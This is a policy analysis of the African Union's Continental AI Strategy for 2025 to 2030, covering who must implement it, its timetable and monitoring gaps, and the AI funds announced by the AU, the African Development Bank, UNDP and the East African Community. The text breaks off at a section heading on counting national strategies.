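# Implementing and Financing the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, 2025–2030

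## What the strategy is and who must carry it out

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a policy framework for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence (AI) across Africa. Ministers from the African Union's member states adopted it in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July 2024. Governments and continental bodies are to carry it out between 2025 and 2030. The strategy supports Agenda 2063, the African Union's fifty-year development plan. It aims to draw economic and social benefit from AI and to limit the harm AI can do to African people, cultures and institutions.

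The African Union (AU) is an intergovernmental organisation of all 55 African states, which replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its Assembly of heads of state and government takes the most important decisions. Below the Assembly is the Executive Council, made up of ministers, usually foreign ministers. Ministers who share a portfolio, such as communications, meet in Specialised Technical Committees and send proposals to the Council. The African Union Commission (AUC) in Addis Ababa is the secretariat, and the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) in South Africa runs development programmes. Regional economic communities (RECs) are subregional blocs, such as ECOWAS in West Africa, the East African Community and SADC in southern Africa, that work between the continental bodies and national governments. The AU cannot legislate for its members as the European Union can,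 so most of the strategy depends on what national governments choose to do.

### From a 2019 request to adoption

In 2019, communications ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked AU member states to form an AI working group that would study a common African position, a continent-wide training framework and a think tank to assess joint projects. The next step the AU records came in November 2023, when ministers approved a Conceptual Framework with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed that framework at its 44th session, held in Addis Ababa on 14–15 February 2024 (African Union, *Decisions*, 2024), and told the AUC to speed up work on a full text.

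The AUC soon set up a Working Group on AI, drawn from member states and pan-African organisations, to guide the drafting. It also scheduled online hearings, open to anyone, for 19–24 April; the programme is in the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support.

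More than 130 ministers and experts met online on 11–13 June 2024, and the communications ministers unanimously endorsed the draft. The headline of the African Union's press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), was premature, because the release itself refers both texts to the Executive Council "for consideration and adoption". The Council considered them in Accra five weeks later. Its formal decision, in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) from the 45th session, uses the word "endorses", while the strategy's acknowledgements use "adopted" for the same act.

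### Focus areas and action areas

In the executive summary the African Union groups the strategy under five focus areas:

- harnessing AI's benefits
- addressing its risks
- building capabilities, from electricity and data centres to skills and research
- fostering regional and international cooperation
- stimulating public and private investment

A later chapter has six, because it counts governance and regulation separately.

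The strategy sets out fifteen action areas under these. They start with governance and regulation, followed by AI adoption in the public sector, in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education, and in private firms. The next areas are start-ups, data and computing infrastructure, media and information literacy, skills, and research. The rest are ethical principles, technical standards for safety and security, investment, cooperation within Africa, a larger African role in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the world.

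### The African Union Commission

The summary closes with a "Call for Action" to four groups: the AUC, member states, the private sector and development partners. The AUC has the longest list. The African Union calls on it to:

- write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the differences between member states;
- carry out African-led research on the risks of AI to people, labour markets and value systems;
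- convene policy dialogues, and bring AI into the AU's development agenda and its partnerships abroad;
- host an annual conference on AI safety and security, and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security;
- find new ways of raising money for AI skills, research and capabilities;
- take an inventory of Africa's AI research centres and think tanks, and help member states cooperate on research.

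The chapter on international cooperation also makes the AUC responsible for leading Africa's part in global negotiations on AI governance and for overseeing a mechanism to coordinate member states, RECs and AU organs.

In July 2024 the Executive Council gave the AUC three further jobs: to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, to develop separate AI strategies for critical sectors, and to submit the text to the UN Secretary-General. Because the 2025 conference is a single event on AI in general, holding it would not by itself meet the call for a yearly meeting on safety and security.

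Those tasks have a clear owner. The body of the strategy also contains more than a hundred "associated actions", most of them written without a subject to show who should act: establish an advisory board, designate centres of excellence, create a portal. One of the more ambitious is a regional AI ethics board, which would review applications from research groups planning large systems with a significant impact on African societies. It has no named founder, host or funder. In practice, such work falls to the AUC unless the implementation plan assigns it to somebody else.

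### Member states

The African Union leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" with its member states. Their main duty is domestication, the AU's word for turning a continental policy into national strategies, laws and budgets. Under the Call for Action, each government should write a national AI strategy with governance mechanisms, train AI specialists and keep them in Africa, and declare AI a national priority backed by domestic money. It should also promote start-ups and young people's digital skills, and develop flexible rules for the safety and security of advanced systems.

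African countries differ widely in electricity, broadband, skills, computing power and data law, and the AU promises support fitted to each country. By the AU's count, only six of its 55 member states had a stand-alone AI strategy when it adopted the continental one: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

The strategy assigns fewer tasks to private firms and development partners. Firms should invest in AI with local innovators and help build African datasets, computing capacity and skills. Partners should support this work and direct it at problems such as food security, health and climate adaptation.

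### The regional economic communities

The Call for Action has no separate list for the RECs, although the implementation chapter gives them a share in a "central role". Their tasks are scattered through the text. They are to help governments find gaps in regulation, and they "can play a key role" in encouraging public and private investment in their regions, though this wording is more a suggestion than a duty. Subregional forums are to bring together the AU, the RECs and international partners to exchange ideas and promote the use of AI, but the African Union does not state who should organise them. The RECs are the natural hosts, but they are not instructed to hold the forums.

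### AUDA-NEPAD and its own roadmap

AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, describes itself as the AU's technical implementation arm, yet the continental strategy gives it no task. The strategy names it in the acknowledgements, in the list of abbreviations, among the members of the drafting task force, and in connection with a 2021 report on AI. The implementation chapter calls for "Implementing Agencies" to help carry out the strategy and to receive training to do so, but it doesn't name them. AUDA-NEPAD is the obvious candidate, though this is an inference.

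AUDA-NEPAD had meanwhile been preparing its own AI roadmap. The first draft was dated February 2024, the same month the Executive Council gave the AUC its mandate. It covered 2024–2033 and came from the AU High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of experts that advises the AU and its members. The draft was plainly an input to someone else's work at that point, since it was subtitled as a contribution towards a continental strategy and carried a disclaimer that its findings did not necessarily represent the view of the agency or of member states.

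A year later, with the continental strategy in place, AUDA-NEPAD issued a new version for 2025–2030. The agency calls it a "complementary resource" that translates high-level policy into practical steps. But the governance chapter goes well beyond that, naming AUDA-NEPAD the "lead agency" for AI implementation and the AUC and the RECs "facilitators of policy harmonisation".

| Function | Continental strategy, July 2024 | AUDA-NEPAD roadmap, February 2025 |
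|---|---|---|
| Coordination | AUC, through a mechanism with states, RECs and AU organs | AUDA-NEPAD |
| Raising money | AUC | AUDA-NEPAD in the lead |
| Expert advice | An Advisory Board on AI, with no founder named | An AI Governance Advisory Council, on AUDA-NEPAD's proposal |
| Progress dashboard | "The AU", with no body named | AUDA-NEPAD, with the AUC, RECs and national bodies |
| National AI policies | Member states | Member states |

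The strategy fairly clearly ranks above the 2025 roadmap. The Executive Council endorsed the strategy in Accra, and the roadmap appeared seven months later, so the Accra decision gives the roadmap no authority. This ranking does not settle who must do the work, and the AU has a history of trouble dividing work among its bodies. At the same Accra session, the AU repeated a July 2022 instruction that the African Union Commission (AUC) set up a working group on overlap and duplication among AU organs, agencies and departments.

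CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticised the number of documents before the second roadmap existed. Its paper *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy* discusses the strategy alongside the first roadmap and an earlier AUDA-NEPAD white paper. CIPIT worries that each country will pick the priorities that suit it and that implementation will fragment. It recommends treating the strategy as a collection of the views in all these documents. That may work for principles, which largely agree, but it cannot work for coordination, because the strategy and the 2025 roadmap put different bodies in charge.

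### What legal force the strategy has

The strategy guides governments but does not bind them. In the operative paragraphs, the African Union "requests" member states to support implementation, promote the strategy in global negotiations and ensure access to energy. These paragraphs set no deadline for a national strategy and no penalty for not having one.

The opening of the same decision is even more restrictive. The Council stressed that the decision "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union" and recalled a moratorium on new AU bodies and offices. These paragraphs apply to the AI strategy but were not aimed at it specifically, since they cover a set of committee reports on matters from sport to defence. Endorsement of the strategy does not create the advisory board, the ethics board or any other new AU structure or budget, which would have to go through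 the AU's policy organs separately.

At the Accra session, the Council imposed sanctions on 22 named states that had fallen behind on their AU membership contributions. Neither the AI strategy nor the decision endorsing it sets a comparable penalty for a government that ignores the strategy.

A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014, but the convention needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. The fifteenth came only in 2023, and most AU members had still not accepted the convention's obligations. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, Akana and King'ori judge that with so few ratifications the convention has had limited influence. The AI strategy took five months from mandate to adoption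 and addresses all 55 member states. For a technology that changes within months, that is a reasonable argument for choosing a strategy over a treaty, but a strategy leaves the AU with only persuasion, money and technical help as tools.

### One action, from Addis Ababa to a ministry

The strategy recommends that states that had no national AI strategy in July 2024 write one, but the AUC must act first. The African Union promises governments readiness assessments, peer exchanges and model laws they can adapt. That help requires staff, money and an implementation plan that tailors it to each country. The AU concedes in the strategy that it must first build internal capacity, "especially at the AU", and the Accra decision included no budget for any of this. If AUDA-NEPAD offers assistance under its own roadmap, a ministry may also have two AU bodies advising it on the same national strategy.

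The regional economic community (REC) comes next. It may do nothing, or it may convene a forum where officials compare drafts with neighbours that already have a strategy, and where the bloc might agree on common rules for sharing data. A country that belongs to two RECs, as Tanzania does with the East African Community and SADC, may receive different advice from each or find that each has left the subject to the other.

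The last body to act is the national ministry, usually the one for communications and technology. The AU wants it to consult the public openly on the draft, including business, universities and civil society, and to set priorities that match the country's development plan. The ministry then needs approval from the cabinet and money from the treasury, and the action probably stalls most easily at this step. Communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June 2024, but their endorsement does not commit finance ministries to anything. A finished draft can wait indefinitely, and neither the AUC nor the REC can use the strategy to force a decision.

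A government can also write a national AI strategy without going through this chain, as six states had already done. Akana and King'ori found that many existing national strategies shared principles with the continental one, even when they predated it. A national strategy published after July 2024 is therefore weak evidence that domestication has worked. A national strategy that explicitly draws on the continental one, or a record that the AUC helped draft it, would be much stronger evidence.

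## The timetable, the 2027 review and the monitoring system

The timetable for all this work takes up three short paragraphs of the strategy's implementation chapter. The African Union divides the work into two phases, with a review between them:

| Period | Stage | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparation | "Preparatory activities", with no list |
| 2025–2026 | Phase I | Governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising, training, toolkits and workshops, an AI advisory board, centres of excellence |
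| 2027 | Midterm review | Better indicators and better implementation |
| From 2028 | Phase II | "Core projects and actions", chosen in the light of the review |

Phase I covers the "beginning of all the activities" in the fifteen action areas. The training is for staff at the AU, the RECs, specialised agencies and national governments. Other chapters give subjects for the toolkits, including AI investment, good conditions for start-ups, and training for teachers, diplomats, members of parliament, journalists and civil servants. The centres of excellence are to cover agriculture, health, education, climate adaptation, and AI safety and security. The AU only has to "designate" these centres, so it could keep the promise by naming existing institutes.

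Nearly everything due in Phase I is a document, a meeting, a course or a committee. The AU and its members could complete the phase without putting any AI system into use. Starting with this groundwork is sensible if projects follow, but the strategy does not list the "core projects" for Phase II. Someone still has to choose them, either in the implementation plan or during the 2027 review.

### The year between the phases

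Under the adopted text, Phase II "will commence in 2028". Some summaries instead date it to 2027–2030, which leaves no gap between the phases.

That leaves 2027 outside both phases. The African Union gives no instructions for Phase I work unfinished at the end of 2026. The core projects have three years at most, from 2028 to 2030. The "five-year timeframe between 2025 and 2030" spans six calendar years. The drafters may have counted two years for Phase I and three for Phase II and left out the review year. If the five years run from January 2025, they end in December 2029, and the core projects have only two years.

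The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, circulated in May 2024, does not explain the gap. Its implementation chapter gives no dates for its "two waves", so the drafters apparently added the phase dates in the last weeks before adoption. The draft also places the midterm review in "2007", evidently a misprint for 2027.

In the 2025 version of AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa*, the first stage runs from 2025 to 2027 and includes pilot projects and new regulatory structures. The second stage follows without a gap year, from 2028 to 2030. A ministry that follows the roadmap may therefore still be launching pilots in 2027, when the AUC is reviewing whether the groundwork is complete.

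Phase II depends on the findings of the 2027 review, but the African Union names no reviewer, month or budget for it. Findings that arrive in late 2027 would probably come too late for many governments' 2028 budgets, and the core projects would lose more of their three years.

### The five-year implementation plan

The May 2024 draft gives a good idea of what the AUC's five-year implementation plan should contain. It refers readers to an Appendix A for the actions, outcomes, targets, performance indicators, schedule and cost, but its table of contents lists no such appendix. The African Union had also not yet settled the cost of the regional programmes, which the draft lists as the placeholder "ZZZ million", with no currency.

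Officials expected to fill these gaps quickly. In *Validation of the AU, AI continental strategy, May 9-10 2024*, an invitation to an online review of the draft, Lydia (2024) told participants that the plan "will be populated" before the ministers met in June. The text that the Executive Council adopted in July omits the reference to Appendix A and the placeholder sum, and leaves the plan for the AUC to prepare later.

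In its statements, the AU soon treated the plan as finished. In a press release of 28 August 2024, less than six weeks after adoption, the African Union (2024) described the strategy as "complemented by a five-year Implementation Plan". In April 2025, after the AUC's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at the Global AI Summit on Africa, the African Union (2025) stated that it was supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan".

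Each statement lists seven priorities, and the two lists largely match: harmonised national strategies, keeping talent in Africa, investment, adoption in priority sectors, research, cooperation, and legal protection against bias and misuse. Neither list gives a date, cost or responsible body for any item, and both could have been compiled from the strategy itself. The statements are good evidence that officials talk about a plan, but not that a finished one exists.

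No published version of the implementation plan was known by December 2026. In June 2026 the African Union's web page for the strategy had the text in four languages and links to four related policies, but no link to an implementation plan.

The communications ministers would be an obvious group to approve one. They held regular sessions in 2019 and 2023 and also met in October 2021, so if they kept to a two-year pattern, their next session would have been in late 2025. The African Union's page for their committee showed no session after June 2024. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the newest item on the page dated from August 2024 and the AU may have stopped updating it.

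The AUC may have an internal version of the plan that could guide its own staff, but a finance ministry cannot budget around a plan it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check progress against it. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap does not fulfil the AUC's task, although its stages and milestones make it easy to mistake for the missing plan.

### The monitoring tools

The African Union promises six main sources of information on progress.

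| Tool | What goes in, and from whom | What comes out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI readiness index | Indicators for the priority areas in each national AI strategy; no named supplier | A measure of each member state's progress | No edition known |
| Monitoring portal | The strategy's own tasks; no named supplier | Not specified | No launch known |
| Web dashboard | Data from member states, regional observatories and research studies | Progress on benefits, risks and capabilities | No launch known |
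| Regional AI observatories | Data that the observatories collect against the strategy's targets | Analysis for the AU | At least one observatory exists; no reporting arrangement known |
| Member states' reports | Budgets, funding and targets, from governments | Each government's evaluation of its own strategy | No common format or deadline in the strategy; no reports known |
| Midterm review | Not specified; presumably all of the above | Better indicators and implementation | Due in 2027 |

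The portal and the dashboard may be the same website, since the strategy does not explain how they differ.

In May 2026, the OECD's AI policy database still listed the African Union strategy's readiness index and midterm review as planned activities.

The observatories are the most advanced part of the monitoring system, though the AU did not create them for this purpose. The African Observatory on Responsible AI has had Canadian and Swedish development funding since 2022, two years before the strategy. The AU wants such observatories to collect data "based on targets of the continental AI strategy", but this is difficult because the strategy has few targets.

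The readiness index is to track each country in the priority areas of its own national AI strategy. Most governments had no strategy in July 2024, and a government without one has no priority areas to track. Countries with different priorities would also be hard to compare. The index could show whether a country is keeping its own promises, but it would be a poor measure of the continent's overall readiness.

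Governments' reports are probably the most important input, because only governments know what they have budgeted and spent. They are also the easiest to withhold. The strategy sets no reporting date, and the AUC cannot demand a report. If governments do not send figures, the dashboard will have to rely on observatories and outside studies.

In August 2025 the AUC and the African Capacity Building Foundation held a five-day workshop in Lusaka, Zambia, for officials from member states. IT-Online reported that it covered how to use AI to monitor and report on the second ten-year plan of Agenda 2063. Despite its similar name, the workshop was unrelated to monitoring the AI strategy.

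### Few targets and no agreed baselines

The strategy has fifteen objectives "foreseen to be reached by 2030", but most begin with verbs such as "promote", "accelerate", "encourage" or "stimulate". The objective to "accelerate public and private investment in AI in Africa" has no target amount or baseline, so a reviewer in 2027 could not judge whether Africa was halfway to meeting it.

Apart from marking an annual media literacy week, the only countable commitments are the AUC's yearly safety conference and two forums on financing responsible AI between 2025 and 2030. The May 2024 draft scheduled the first forum for the beginning of 2025 and the second for 2027. The final strategy dropped those dates, so the AU has until the end of 2030 to hold both.

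The strategy does contain figures that could serve as baselines, although the African Union presents them only as background:

- six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024
- internet use of 40% in 2023
- 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023
- more than 2,400 organisations working on AI innovation

None of these has a target. If Africa's share of data centres rose to 2.5%, a reviewer could report the increase but could not judge whether it was enough. The increase also would not show that the strategy had helped, because companies can build data centres for reasons unrelated to it.

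The 2027 review will therefore work best as an audit of Phase I. Reviewers can check whether the advisory board exists, which toolkits the AUC has issued, how many safety conferences it has held and how many governments have written a strategy since July 2024. These checks would be easy and useful, but they would not show whether AI is doing more good or less harm in Africa.

The African Union also wants the review to "refine indicators", which requires indicators to exist already. If the AUC has neither an index nor a published plan by then, the reviewers will have to write the first indicators themselves. The baseline would then date from 2027, two years into the strategy, and nobody could measure what changed in Phase I.

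### Outside indices that could stand in

The closest substitute is an annual index that the UN Economic Commission for Africa has pledged to publish. The pledge appears in *African AI Readiness and Maturity Data Stories*, an entry on the website of PARIS21, an international statistics partnership. The index would use a common framework to assess infrastructure, data, governance and skills, drawing on statistics, document reviews, expert checks and consultations with governments. It would also examine how well national statistics offices are prepared for AI.

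The Commission planned to start mapping policies and computing resources by September 2026 and to test the method on some countries and sectors by December. The first edition of the index is due between January and June 2027, in time for the midterm review if the work stays on schedule. A first edition can compare countries in 2027 but cannot measure their progress since 2024. The AUC is listed as a supporter, but the pledge does not mention the continental strategy, so the index may not be the one the AU promised.

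Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes an older index with results from before the strategy. According to Condia's *African countries rank lowest on the AI readiness index globally*, the 2022 edition ranked 181 countries on 39 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Sub-Saharan Africa had 21 of the 25 lowest scores. The African Union's strategy cites the 2023 edition, in which Mauritius led the region with 53.27. The reviewers could compare old and new editions to identify a trend, if the method had not changed much. But a government could complete everything expected of it in Phase I and still move little in the ranking, because the score also depends on infrastructure and a technology sector that take many years to build.

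In the May 2024 draft, the African Union planned to draw on another source, the Global Index on Responsible AI, which had first-hand data on responsible AI use and development in more than 40 African countries, but the adopted text does not mention the index. It would suit the strategy's aims on ethics and governance better than a general readiness score.

For national policies, the reviewers could also use the open-access tools that the African AI Governance Index Foundation, a Ghanaian organisation, launched in Accra in February 2026. Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future* (2026) describes a collection of data on national AI strategies, regulation and computing infrastructure. The foundation's founder, Kwame A. A. Opoku, told MyJoyOnline, in *African AI Governance Index launches first continental AI intelligence platform*, that this information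 had been scattered across government websites and consultants' reports. The foundation counts 54 AU member states, but the AU has 55. The foundation's tracker could save the AUC much of the work of identifying which governments have a policy, but the AUC would still need the governments' own figures to learn whether they had funded it.

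## Where the money is meant to come from

Fundraising is a Phase I task, so it should have been well under way by December 2026. The African Union covers it in one paragraph of the strategy's implementation chapter. The AU and its member states are to "invest in and work with all partners" to raise finance, technical help, data and knowledge. The paragraph gives no total cost, budget line or amount that any government must contribute.

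Other chapters contain five more concrete financing actions:

- an AI financing strategy, to speed up the continental strategy and support national ones
- a regional fund for responsible AI, combining development funds with private and philanthropic money
- assessments of how ready countries are for AI investment
- a toolkit to help governments and firms invest more
- two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030

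The regional fund had evidently not opened by April 2026. That month, the African Union Peace and Security Council (PSC), the AU organ for conflict prevention and security, asked the AUC in its *Communiqué* (2026) to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI. The other four actions have not been confirmed as complete. The Nairobi AI Forum of February 2026 included a session on capital for start-ups, but it would not count as one of the AU's two financing forums because Kenya, Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) hosted it.

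In the strategy's investment chapter, the AU wants AI development to rely mainly on African governments and firms, so that the continent controls its own systems. But it concedes that finance from African firms is "insignificant", and it puts the financing strategy, the fund and the forums in the chapter on partnerships with other regions. The AU therefore seems to expect much of the money to come from abroad.

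Reports on these sums often mix up money announced, money committed in a budget or signed agreement, and money spent. Most of the large figures below are announcements.

### African Union and national budgets

Member states fund the AU's regular budget through annual contributions. The 2025 budget was $200 million, of which they had paid $146.22 million (73%), according to a report Nigeria presented to the Executive Council in July 2025, as summarised by Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information and National Orientation. This money is committed, but it has to support the whole organisation, and the Accra decision allocated none of it to the AI strategy.

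Decisions from the same July session show that the African Union had little room for additions to its budget. The Council added $4.7 million to the 2025 budget for purposes such as staff of the continental free trade area and sittings of the Pan-African Parliament, but nothing for AI. It also noted the "limited" balance of the reserve fund that pays for many such requests. It separately approved $26.7 million to fight mpox, with 81% to come from partners. Since the AU needs outside money even for an epidemic, it will almost certainly need it for AI too.

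According to Channel Africa, Youssouf, the AUC's chairperson, said that the AU had only 30% of the staff and about 25% of the budget it needed, and that its 2027 budget would be austere. The strategy's midterm review is due that year.

National budgets probably matter more than the AU's. Some governments were already paying for AI institutes, university centres and start-ups when the AU adopted the strategy. Total national spending on AI is unknown without reports from governments, and the strategy sets no minimum for it.

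### Technical support and other partner money

UNESCO has contributed expertise to the strategy's drafting and to the AU's framework for media and information literacy. The AU also recommends UNESCO's free online course to officials. UNESCO has already delivered some of this help, but the strategy does not estimate its monetary value, and it does not include money for infrastructure such as data centres.

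Other partners have offered computing power and capital. *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026), the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's report on the February event, lists 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, for 130 African innovators. The partners are the Italian computing centre Cineca, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. Split evenly, the hours come to about 11,500 per innovator, or one GPU running continuously for sixteen months. That is enough for a small team to adapt an existing model, but far too little to train a leading one. The report also lists a start-up programme with an initial €50 million for investment.

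The United Arab Emirates has committed to a much larger programme, worth $1 billion, for AI in education, agriculture and infrastructure in African countries, according to Njaaga's *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. The sum is five times the AU's regular budget for 2025.

### The $60 billion Africa AI Fund

Ministers and officials announced the largest proposed sum, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, when they signed a declaration at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The fund would draw on public, private and philanthropic capital and invest in infrastructure, African companies, training and research.

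The full text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has only two sentences on the fund. They name no contributor, manager or opening date, and they don't divide the $60 billion between public and private money. The signatories write "we shall" for most of their other promises, but write that the fund "will be established", without specifying who should establish it. The declaration announces the money but commits nobody to pay it, and a technology minister's signature does not allocate money in a national budget.

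The declaration's 54 signatories are 52 states, the AU itself and Smart Africa, a separate alliance of about 40 African states and private partners that works on digital policy. The three AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank (AfDB), the continent's main development lender, and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at the Nairobi forum in February 2026 to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035. The Italian Embassy's report calls the event a "Co-Design Launch", which is probably more accurate, because the partners were still designing the programme and had no fund open for applications.

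By October the plan was more specific. In its press release, UNDP (2026) said the partners would start in five countries, which it did not name, and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they would first study where AI could raise productivity, then find public and private projects and prepare them for financing. Finally, they would bring governments, investors and regional economic communities together on an investment platform.

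The partners now spoke of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year over the next decade, which can include organising other people's money. The $10 billion is therefore a target for raising money, and the partners could count a private investor's data centre towards it even if the investor had planned to build it anyway. The October release does not separate the AfDB's own lending from everyone else's money, and it still invites governments, investors and philanthropies to join.

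Estimates of the jobs that would follow have changed too:

| Date | Source | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AfDB launch release | Up to 40 million by 2035 |
| February 2026 | Italian Embassy's report on the forum | Up to 45 million by 2035 |
| October 2026 | AfDB release | 25 million by 2035 |
| October 2026 | UNDP release | 25 million, with no separate date |

The bank gave the 40 million figure in its launch release, available in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). It gave the 25 million figure in the October release, available in allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Neither October release explains the drop. The later figure, 25 million, is the one to use. The 45 million figure, from a co-host's summary of the event, is the weakest of the three.

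Even at the lower estimate of 25 million jobs, $10 billion comes to only $400 a job. At 40 million, it comes to $250. Hardly any lasting job costs so little to create, so the estimates make sense only if the programme leads to far more investment and growth than it funds directly. The October wording allows for this, since the money "can contribute to" the jobs.

### The East African Community's fund

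Ministers for technology, science and East African Community (EAC) affairs from the bloc's eight member states endorsed a declaration on AI at a conference in Kigali from 30 March to 1 April 2026. Member states also agreed to create a Regional AI Technologies Fund. Agaba reported in *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* that the fund is to support research and turn it into products. iAfrica expects the fund to use blended finance, in which public or donor money makes an investment safe enough to attract private capital.

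It is safer to say that the member states "agreed to establish" the fund, although Nkurunziza's *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund* says they "launched" it. The official conference report, *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa* (Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues, 2026), leaves the conference's resolutions to individual institutions, chiefly the partners that organised the event. These institutions are to report back at the next conference, in Tanzania in March 2028. A fund could open sooner, but nobody has to account for it to the conference before then.

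### The African Fund for AI

In paragraph 14 of its April 2026 communiqué, the PSC asked the AUC to "expedite" the fund, which would finance AI infrastructure and start-ups across the continent, with particular support for technology companies led by young people. The paragraph gives no amount, source of capital or deadline. The word "expedite" suggests that somebody had already raised the idea, but the paragraph does not cite an earlier decision.

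This is formally separate from the $60 billion fund, although the two have similar purposes. The Peace and Security Council's communiqué acknowledges AI meetings in Algiers and Addis Ababa but does not mention the Kigali declaration. The AUC might one day merge the two.

The PSC also wants the AUC to follow "due process", which can be slow. The Executive Council approved an African Epidemic Fund in February 2025, and five months later it was still pressing Africa CDC, the AU's health agency, to finish the operating manual. In April 2026, the AI fund was still only a request from one AU organ to the secretariat.

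In a conference speech in November 2026, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the AfDB, proposed another fund, a $10 billion "African AI frontier Technology Fund" that would anchor a drive to raise $50 billion over ten years, according to *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology* (Odoh, 2026). Adesina cannot commit the bank's money, and his proposed fund is separate from the AI 10 Billion Initiative, although the figures match.

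### How the sums compare

The Kigali declaration sets no period for raising the $60 billion. Spread over the six calendar years from 2025 to 2030, it comes to $10 billion a year:

| Source | Per year | Multiple of the AU's 2025 regular budget | Per African per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, if spread over 2025–2030 | $10 billion | 50 | $6.85 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion | 5 | $0.68 |
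| AU regular budget, 2025, for all purposes | $200 million | 1 | $0.14 |

The last column uses the strategy's population figure of 1.46 billion. The AU's regular budget leaves out money from partners, so the organisation's full spending is higher and the true multiples are smaller, though they would still be large.

If the 52 signatory states split the $60 billion equally, each would pay about $192 million a year, nearly as much as all AU members together owed to the regular budget in 2025. By the middle of that year, members had paid only 73% of what they owed. The Africa AI Fund therefore depends on private investors and foreign donors for most of its capital, despite the strategy's preference for African money. Delay also increases the amount needed each year. If the fund started from nothing in January 2027, it would need $15 billion a year to reach $60 billion by the end of 2030.

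The announcements cannot be added together to give a meaningful total, because the same AfDB loan or private data centre could count towards several of them.

### Whether capital is what Africa lacks

An obvious criticism of these pledges is that they exceed what existing institutions and infrastructure can use. A data centre needs reliable electricity, a start-up needs engineers and customers, and a fund needs staff who can pick projects and check the accounts. The PSC itself points to gaps in electricity, computing power, data and expertise. In East Africa, Sibomana and colleagues list limited technical capacity, fragmented infrastructure and a lack of coordinated AI governance. The AU has less than a third of the staff it needs, so the AUC would also struggle to supervise a fund that invested fifty times the AU's regular budget each year.

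The AfDB, by contrast, states in its October release, as carried by allAfrica, that capital for energy, data and skills "already exists" among governments, development lenders and private investors, and that they need "a shared focus". On this view, existing capital could pay to close the energy and skills gaps if investors agreed on where to put it.

The bank's argument has some merit. The worldwide boom in AI investment shows that there is plenty of capital for AI, but a month later the AfDB warned that Africa was gaining little from it, according to *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026). Investors may have good reasons to stay away, however, such as power cuts or a shortage of sound projects, and a shared focus would not remove those. The AfDB and UNDP seem to know this, since they plan to devote a whole stage of their programme to getting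 projects ready for finance. The bank is more clearly right about the lack of focus. Within twenty months, ministers, banks and AU bodies announced or requested four separate funds and programmes with much the same purposes, and Adesina then proposed a fifth.

### Which money is tied to the strategy

None of the five is bound to the continental strategy's priorities. Their links to it range from a citation to nothing at all:

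| Fund or programme | Link to the continental strategy |
|---|---|
| African Fund for AI | The PSC welcomes the strategy in the same communiqué, but links the fund to the AU's agenda on youth, peace and security |
| Africa AI Fund | The Kigali declaration cites the strategy in its preamble and its governance clause, but not in the clause on the fund |
| East African fund | Indirect, through the EAC's own AI strategy |
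| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Neither the launch release nor the October releases mention the strategy |
| Adesina's proposal | No link known |

The African Fund for AI comes closest to the regional fund that the strategy calls for, because the AUC would set it up and also coordinates the strategy. It could become that regional fund if the AUC wrote the strategy's priorities into the fund's rules.

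At the Kigali conference, ministers reaffirmed their alignment with the East African Community's own AI strategy (TechAfrica News, 2026), which officials designed to fit the AU's (New Vision). But in November 2026 that strategy was still a draft that ministers had yet to adopt (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

AI 10 Billion follows the AfDB's 2025 report on AI and productivity. The bank expects 58% of the economic gains from AI to come from agriculture, trade, manufacturing, finance and health. The AU's priority sectors include agriculture and health, but also education and climate adaptation, which are not among the bank's five. A school project could therefore fit the AU strategy and still rank low in a programme focused on productivity.

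The AU has not yet chosen the continental strategy's core projects, so even a willing investor would find it hard to follow the strategy closely. Meanwhile, investors can claim that almost any AI investment in Africa supports it.

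## What governments and African Union bodies have done since July 2024

National AI strategies have advanced further than any other part of Phase I. The African Union counted six stand-alone strategies in July 2024. By late 2026, the best available figure was 17, just under a third of the AU's 55 members.

### Counting national strategies

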